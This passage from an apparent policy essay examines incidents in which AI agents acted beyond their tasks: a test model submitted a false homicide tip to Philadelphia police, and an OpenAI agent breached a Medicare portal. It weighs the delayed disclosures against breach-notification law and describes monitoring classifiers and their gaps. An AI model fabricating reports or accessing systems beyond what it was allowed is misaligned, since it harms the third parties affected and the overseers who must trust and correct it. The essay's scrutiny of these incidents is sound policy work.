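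The Philadelphia case began as a test in which Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Late on July 18, the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip from a witness who didn't exist. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions."

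Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude's false tip in its test logs on September 28. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Two days later, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

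| Event | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | June 19 | July 18 |
| The company finds out | By August 12 (day 54) | September 28 (day 72) |
| The company tells the affected body | September 10 (day 83) | October 7 (day 81) |
| The public learns | September 24 (day 97) | October 9 (day 83) |

The total delays were nearly the same but had different causes. OpenAI held its finding for at least 29 days before sending the email, whereas Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of the time and took nine days to tell the police.

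The authorities complained about both kinds of delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The Philadelphia police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

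Neither act seems to have done much direct damage. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The police website had marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic described the real-world impact of all the cases in its report as "minimal".

But Anthropic could not have known from its own logs whether a detective had spent a week on the tip. Only the police could check that, which is a good reason to set a low threshold for disclosure when the recipient is an organisation that can investigate. If the operator may stay silent whenever it thinks the harm is small, the party that knows least about the harm decides whether anyone looks for it.

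OpenAI's email also shows how a notice can arrive without informing anyone. It went to an inbox for tip-offs, and its subject was a "security vulnerability", much like the reports that outside researchers send. An operator whose agent has breached a government system should telephone the agency's security staff and make clear that its own agent did it. Courts ask whether someone who really wanted to inform the recipient would have used the same means, and that test would require at least that much.

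### Laws that start with a discovery

Breach notification law fits these cases better than credit law, because its duties begin when an organisation discovers something it did not decide to do. Article 33 of the GDPR requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Article 34 also requires the organisation to tell the people concerned when the risk to them is high.

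A "personal data breach" is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Guidance from the European data protection authorities treats accidental alteration as a breach of the data's integrity. Chloe's merged record could therefore qualify, although the company might argue that an error by an agent with a valid login is not a breach of security.

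Two newer laws require reports of AI incidents. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health or a violation of fundamental rights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

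| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | A completed application, or an adverse act on an existing account | 30 days | The applicant | The action, and the main reasons or how to get them |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours | The data protection authority | What happened, roughly how many people and records, likely consequences, and the response |
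| GDPR, Article 34 | Awareness of a breach with a high risk | Without undue delay | The people concerned | What happened in plain language, likely consequences, the response, and a contact |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of the serious incident | Usually 15 days, but 10 after a death and 2 for the gravest cases | The market surveillance authority | A report on the incident, which may be incomplete at first |
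| SB 53 | Discovery of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |

A credit notice explains a decision, whereas the recipient of a breach notice mainly needs to find and repair damage. The police needed the date and the name of the case to find the entry, and an explanation of why the model wrote the tip would have helped them little.

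Of these incident rules, only Article 34 requires notice to the people affected. The AI Act and SB 53 require reports to regulators, who can see patterns that no single victim would notice. But SB 53 exempts its reports from California's public records law, and someone in Chloe's position would never see one.

### Changes under negotiation in Brussels

The EU may soon weaken Article 33. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting a breach to 96 hours and raising the threshold for reporting. Companies must currently report a breach unless it is "unlikely to result in a risk", but under the proposal they would report only one "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025). The same threshold already applies to telling individuals, as McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* notes.

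The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. It also wants a 96-hour reporting deadline and would revise which breaches companies have to report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that companies would use a national entry point in each country instead of the single EU portal the Commission wanted. The current rules still apply. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only after that, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

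The higher threshold matters much more than the extra day. An authority that hears of a breach can currently disagree with the company about the risk and order it to tell the people affected. If companies had to report only breaches they themselves consider high-risk, the authority would rarely hear of the cases where it might disagree. The delivery company could decide that Chloe's mixed-up record poses a moderate risk, and nobody outside the company would review that decision. The change would spare authorities many trivial reports, but a short standard form could save much of the same work while keeping the outside review.

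### No rule required OpenAI or Anthropic to send a notice

None of these laws would have made either company tell the affected body, even if both bodies had been in the right territory.

Credit law does not cover this case because nobody applied for anything. The GDPR does not help either, because it places the duty on the organisation responsible for the data. For a breach of the Medicare portal, that would be Services Australia, not OpenAI. If the files had contained personal data and Services Australia had been an EU agency, its 72 hours would have started when it became reasonably certain of a breach. Counting from September 15, when its staff confirmed the vulnerability, it would have had until September 18 to tell the authority. OpenAI could have kept quiet since August without violating Article 33. Australia's breach law similarly applies to organisations that hold personal information,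 and OpenAI reported no sign that its agent had reached any.

Legislators wrote these rules with criminals in mind, and criminals would not send a notice. Requiring the intruder to give notice makes sense only now that an intruder can be an AI company, which has detailed records of the intrusion, a legal department, and a reputation to protect.

The false tip was not a data breach either, because the model used a form open to anyone and took no data. Instead, it added a false statement to police records. If the tip had accused a real neighbour, he would have had far more reason than most breach victims to want a notice, but breach law would still not clearly have covered him.

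The AI Act's Article 73 depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems, but providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The voluntary code of practice for those providers sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If the Medicare breach had happened in the EU and counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it to the AI Office by August 17, but would not have had to notify Services Australia.

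On the published facts, SB 53 covers neither case, because nobody died or was injured and neither company reported that the agent had deceived it in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe.

If a law had instead required each company to tell the affected body within one of the existing time limits, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| Clock | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
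| Regulation B, 30 days from the act | July 19 | August 17 |
| GDPR, 72 hours from discovery | August 15 | October 1 |
| Proposed GDPR change, 96 hours from discovery | August 16 | October 2 |
| AI Act or SB 53, 15 days from discovery | August 27 | October 13 |
| Actual notice | September 10 | October 7 |

The GDPR's deadline would have required the Medicare notice 26 days earlier, but the Philadelphia notice only six days earlier. Anthropic met the 15-day deadline comfortably, and the police still found the delay unacceptable. Regulation B's deadlines would have fallen much earlier, but neither company could have met them because neither knew by then that there was anything to report.

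### Why a discovery clock rewards not looking

If a company's deadline for sending notice starts when it discovers an incident, it can postpone the deadline by not looking. Suppose a company's agents cause ten reportable incidents a year. Reviewing the logs costs $50,000 and finds all ten, and each notice costs $20,000 in staff time and lost business, so a company that reviews its logs pays $250,000. A company that never looks sends one notice, for the one incident that outsiders discover, and pays $20,000, which is $230,000 less.

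A larger fine for late notice after discovery would not change this calculation, because a company that never looks for incidents is never late in reporting them. The law would have to penalise the company for incidents it should have found. If one incident in ten comes to light, the fine for each one that does would have to exceed $230,000.

Outsiders may discover even fewer than one in ten. In both real cases, the company told the affected body about the act, and the police had the false tip in their records for over 11 weeks without knowing.

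OpenAI and Anthropic both searched for such acts, although nothing in the laws above appears to have required it, but the searches followed publicity. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic began looking for cases in which its models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked another company. Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 evaluation runs. If OpenAI had not disclosed the hack, Anthropic might have found them much later.

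*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search missed a group of transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did. Staff came across the group in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

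Anthropic published that result on September 9, nineteen days before it found the Philadelphia tip. The two findings are consistent, since Anthropic considers the tip much less severe than a break-in. But a search for models breaking into other systems can miss a model that fills in a public form, even though the submission may matter more than a break-in to the person who reads it.

### What a duty to monitor could require

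Some breach laws already partly address breaches that an organisation does not know about. The US rule for health data treats a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. Australia's breach law requires an organisation that suspects a serious breach to assess it, normally within 30 days. The GDPR requires appropriate security, which regulators have read to include monitoring. In 2020 Britain's data protection authority fined the hotel group Marriott £18.4 million over an intrusion that had gone unnoticed for four years, partly because the company had monitored its systems poorly.

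For agents, a rule could combine the health-data standard with a fixed review period. Operators would have to check within seven days what their agents had done to other people's systems, and the law would treat them as knowing what a competent check would have shown. With a 72-hour limit for giving notice, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia by June 29, and Anthropic would have had to tell the police by July 28. Both actual notices came more than 70 days after those dates.

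The technology for faster checks exists. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a human. Blocking an action is better than any notice, because the affected body has nothing to repair. But the classifier probably wouldn't have stopped the false tip, because Anthropic had deliberately sent the model to live web pages and had not forbidden it to use forms. After the incident, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

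A monitor meant to protect outsiders would have to examine the effects of the agent's acts. It would search the action log for every act that took something from another organisation's system or changed something in it, then check whether the task called for that act. It would flag a murder tip in a test of example tasks, and a merge of two conflicting entries in a parcel backlog.

The delivery company doesn't need Anthropic's resources for this because it has only one agent and one log. If the application builder holds the log, the company needs a right to see it. Monitoring a personal agent like Ben's is more intrusive, because a person or another model would be reading his letters to his landlord. For personal agents, the law could limit the automatic check to payments, deletions and forms sent to strangers, and leave ordinary correspondence to the user.

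Operators will object that a low threshold would flood public bodies with reports of harmless form submissions, which is a reasonable concern for a test that may visit thousands of pages. An operator could send each organisation a monthly list of trivial acts and immediately report any access to non-public data or any false statement in an official record. A failed attempt, like the one on the Australian health institute, should at least go on the monthly list, since the institute may want to check its defences.

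Notice to the affected body should also come before publicity. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, and a public announcement can attract attackers while a weakness is still open. Anthropic left the organisations in its report unnamed partly for that reason and partly at their request. Each agency received notice, but the people whose records it holds can't tell whether an AI agent has accessed those records. If an agent has changed or exposed their data, the agency should notify them as soon as the weakness is closed.
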